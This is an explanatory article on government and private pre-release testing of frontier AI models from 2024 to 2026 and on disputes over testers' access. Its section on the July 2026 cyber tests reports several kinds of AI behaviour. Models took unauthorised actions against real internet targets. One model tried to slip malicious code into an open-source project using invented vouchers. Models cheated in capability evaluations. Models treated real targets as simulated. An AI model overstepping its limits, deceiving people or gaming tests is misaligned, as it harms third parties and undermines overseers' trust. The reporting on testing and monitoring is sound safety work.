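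UK AISI has continued to publish independently. Its blog shows that it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. In February 2026 it also announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so safeguards were evidently still breakable, though they may have become much stronger in 2025.

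### The cyber tests of July 2026

The most serious known failure in this work happened on the government side. On 4 August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. The models were working as agents for long stretches without supervision.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. The 19 out-of-bounds actions occurred in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

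In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would; they had not broken out of their test environment. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability. Such settings were common in frontier testing. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, was surprised that the institute had put no limits on the agents' network access. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the unrestricted access and the disabled classifiers.

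UK AISI largely accepted this criticism. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had some warning, because a week before the discovery it had reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Mistakes in the test made matters worse. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI (2026) added that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

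UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring caught it, as nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August, one day before the public did.

At first UK AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for the institute. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers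 therefore advised testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

Private testers had similar trouble that summer. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI on 29 July that a configuration error had connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet, where a model had broken into a real website. Anthropic disclosed three incidents the next day, after a similar error at an outside tester. Anthropic wrote that it had already stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing the records.

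These incidents changed the terms on which Anthropic provides models. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new conditions, which it set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- The test runs in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and the tester checks the seal before every evaluation.
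- The tester first has the model look for ways out of that environment, under close supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, which is safer than telling it that there is no internet.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

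Testers can still ask for internet access, but Anthropic will work with them to decide whether the testers could reliably catch and stop a model that misbehaves. Anthropic did not name UK AISI in these conditions, though the conditions seem to cover it. If so, the company now has a say in how a government body examines its unreleased models, which is a real loss of independence for the tester but hard to call unreasonable after what happened in July.

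OpenAI's commitments were less specific. It promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a tester should stop a run and report an incident. It also planned to bring together national institutes, private testers and other AI companies to work on shared standards.

Stricter limits could make the tests less informative. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", which for some models may mean controlled access to the internet. His company's own error weakens his credibility on this, but he has a point. A model may look harmless in a sealed network only because it lacks the tools a real attacker would have.

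UK AISI is trying to keep some of that realism. It promised live monitoring, finer control over what agents can reach online, and better checks on each test's design. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while making these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

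By then UK AISI had also built a test based on the incident. In late September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release, but supplied its own figures. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

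## Did the companies keep their word, and what did outsiders say?

In 2024, 2025 and 2026, outsiders publicly accused AI companies of bypassing the British testers. In each case, UK AISI seems not to have had the model before its release. But the companies had promised so little in writing that it is hard to prove any of them broke its word.

### The missing tests of early 2024

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have let UK AISI test models before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without first giving the institute access to it. OpenAI and Meta had not given access to the new models they were about to release, according to four people close to the matter. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, concluded in its newsletter that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety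 commitments that conflict with their business interests.

Anthropic's Jack Clark did not dispute the point about Claude 3. "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," he told Politico, adding that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected on principle, saying that companies couldn't jump through hoops "in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Other company sources worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases.

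Clark's argument had some merit, since the institute was new and even its later tests of o1 had technical problems. But Google DeepMind had apparently managed it. Clegg's argument was harder to defend, because Meta had joined the testing plan at a British summit.

Readers soon noticed that nobody could find a published text in which a company promised UK AISI access to its unreleased models, which weakened the charge of a broken promise. The summit statement contained no such promise. In the discussion under the Center for AI Safety newsletter, one participant concluded that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but had not broken any specific written commitment. Another suspected that there had never been more than the summit statement. The newsletter's author then rewrote the opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

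The companies bear some blame for the confusion. Rishi Sunak had announced an agreement to test models before release, and none of the companies seems to have corrected him, even when Politico asked for comment. They may not have wanted to contradict a prime minister while still negotiating with his officials.

Politico may also have missed some private access. One online commenter reported hearing from people at UK AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. They could not say more because information about such models is secret. This report is anonymous and second-hand, and the little published evidence suggests otherwise. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, introduced the institute's first technical results, from April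 tests of models that were already public. Clark did not say that Britain had tested Claude 3, although he had an obvious chance to.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 29 August 2025 the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies had made around the Seoul summit. These commitments were more specific than the Bletchley statement about what companies would disclose. Each company agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks of its models.

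Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It took 22 days to publish a model card, which reports a model's safety tests, and the first version had little on safety. An update on 28 April gave detailed results and mentioned outside testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether UK AISI was among them. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, objected to the delay and the missing names. Google had earlier said that the March release was only "experimental". The signatories replied that this was no excuse when the public could already use the model.

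Google DeepMind told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". It also told Time that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Readers of the first statement alone would probably have assumed that the institute tested the model before release.

The Seoul commitments did not require Google to give the British government an unreleased model, so the late access broke no explicit term. The parliamentarians had a better case on transparency. Under the words "if at all", a company may disclose that no government took part, but Google took five months to explain UK AISI's role. Its best defence is that the commitments set no deadline for disclosure.

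### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released. In it, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of the recent incidents in cyber tests. UK AISI therefore had more reason than usual to test this model. The private evaluator METR did test it.

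Anthropic did not explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to UK AISI's July findings about Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. This only partly explains the decision, because Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released generally with stricter safeguards. Another possible reason is that the company had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the July incidents.

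British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future. The Cabinet Office was milder in public, saying that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that week.

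ITPro and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, both called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. That is wrong if Politico was right about Claude 3. The claim could be true of the period since June 2024, when the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, but there seems to be no public list of the models Anthropic has shared with it.

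#### The White House's request

On 24 September, more than three weeks after the release, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before partner countries received the models. A senior official justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies", almost the same words Clegg had used in 2024.

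Without the date of the White House's request, it is impossible to tell how far Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 was its own. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. The official called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which suggests that it was not new. But OpenAI let the British test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Either the White House had not yet asked OpenAI to wait, or American testers had already finished with Astra, or OpenAI did not comply. Neither company would comment.

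The US government soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI would keep its access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reported that Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but that when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

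The reversal removed an obstacle but did not require any company to share a model. Anthropic seems to have resumed sharing anyway. On 23 October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report on the institute's website, so the two were still working together. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the new system card, includes a part on UK AISI's testing in its contents list. That part is in the chapter on alignment, not the one on cyber capabilities, so it doesn't prove that the institute again received everything it used to.

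### How voluntary is access in the United States?

American officials still describe testing as voluntary, but since June 2026 companies have had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. That month, export controls barred foreigners from Anthropic's best products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already agreed to testing, but to get the controls lifted it tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro.

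A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice, partly because OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

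The administration has declined to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check what a company must hand over or what happens if it refuses. This also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the September request was. Anthropic and OpenAI were formally free to ignore it, but one of them had lost its foreign customers three months earlier, so they may have felt pressure to comply. However, Meta has no announced testing agreement, and the government does not seem to have punished it for that.

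### The independence of the US centre

Who directs the testers matters more if American testing is becoming a condition of release. In November 2026 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the White House's influence over them was growing. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that staff at CAISSI, the American centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News published the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

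Reuters' earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months before. Cairncross's office also asked companies to keep new models from the British, so he has a say both in how Americans test a model and in whether an allied government may check their work.

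Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing them.

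Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support. The centre also has no permanent director. Chris Fall, who got the job after Collin Burns, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

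The centre has always belonged to a department run by a political appointee, so it never had the independence of a court. The 2026 agreements already reflected that appointee's directives. UK AISI also belongs to a government department, so ministers could put pressure on it, but it still publishes its findings, including the embarrassing ones about its own cyber tests.

### Should governments be able to insist?

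The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, argued in 2024 that voluntary access gives the companies too much control. They can decide which models a tester sees, when and in how much detail, and a tester who finds something alarming cannot stop the release. The institute wanted the testing to be backed by legal powers. The Gemini and Mythos disputes support the first part of this criticism, since UK AISI received one model late, did not receive the other before release, and had no legal remedy for either.

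A second criticism is that voluntary testing lets governments put off binding rules. Early in 2024 the British government was planning "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier developers. In November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still described an institute with no legal power to compel access. The delay fits the criticism but doesn't prove it, because a government may hesitate to regulate for other reasons, such as wanting to attract investment. The American evidence is more direct. In September 2026 President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Not all the companies oppose rules, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for mandatory testing that month.

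The institutes and the companies defend voluntary access mainly by pointing to what it has achieved. Testers could start work in 2023 without waiting for a law. The companies later gave them unprotected models, unfinished safeguards and regular meetings with engineers, and it would be hard to write a law that secured that sort of help. A company forced to cooperate might supply only the minimum and send lawyers to the meetings instead of engineers.

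Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, called the British institute "highly effective". They credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, attracting technical talent into government despite lower pay, and building evaluation tools that others have adopted. They took the claim about vulnerabilities from the annual report of the department responsible for the institute, so this part of their verdict is not fully independent.

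A British law would also have limited reach. Parliament could require tests of any model sold in Britain, but a company could avoid this by not selling its model there, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations. The US government could also forbid the export of a model that British law required a company to hand over. Legal powers would have been more useful against Google in 2025, when the model was already on sale in Britain and no foreign government was preventing tests.

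Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore advise the institute to depend less on early access. It could make Inspect, its free testing software, the industry's standard tool, help the government set requirements for private testing firms, and do more research on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The institute would need a wider mandate from ministers to support the private firms. Under these proposals, Britain would have a role that no American official could suspend, but it would not learn from them what an unreleased model can do.
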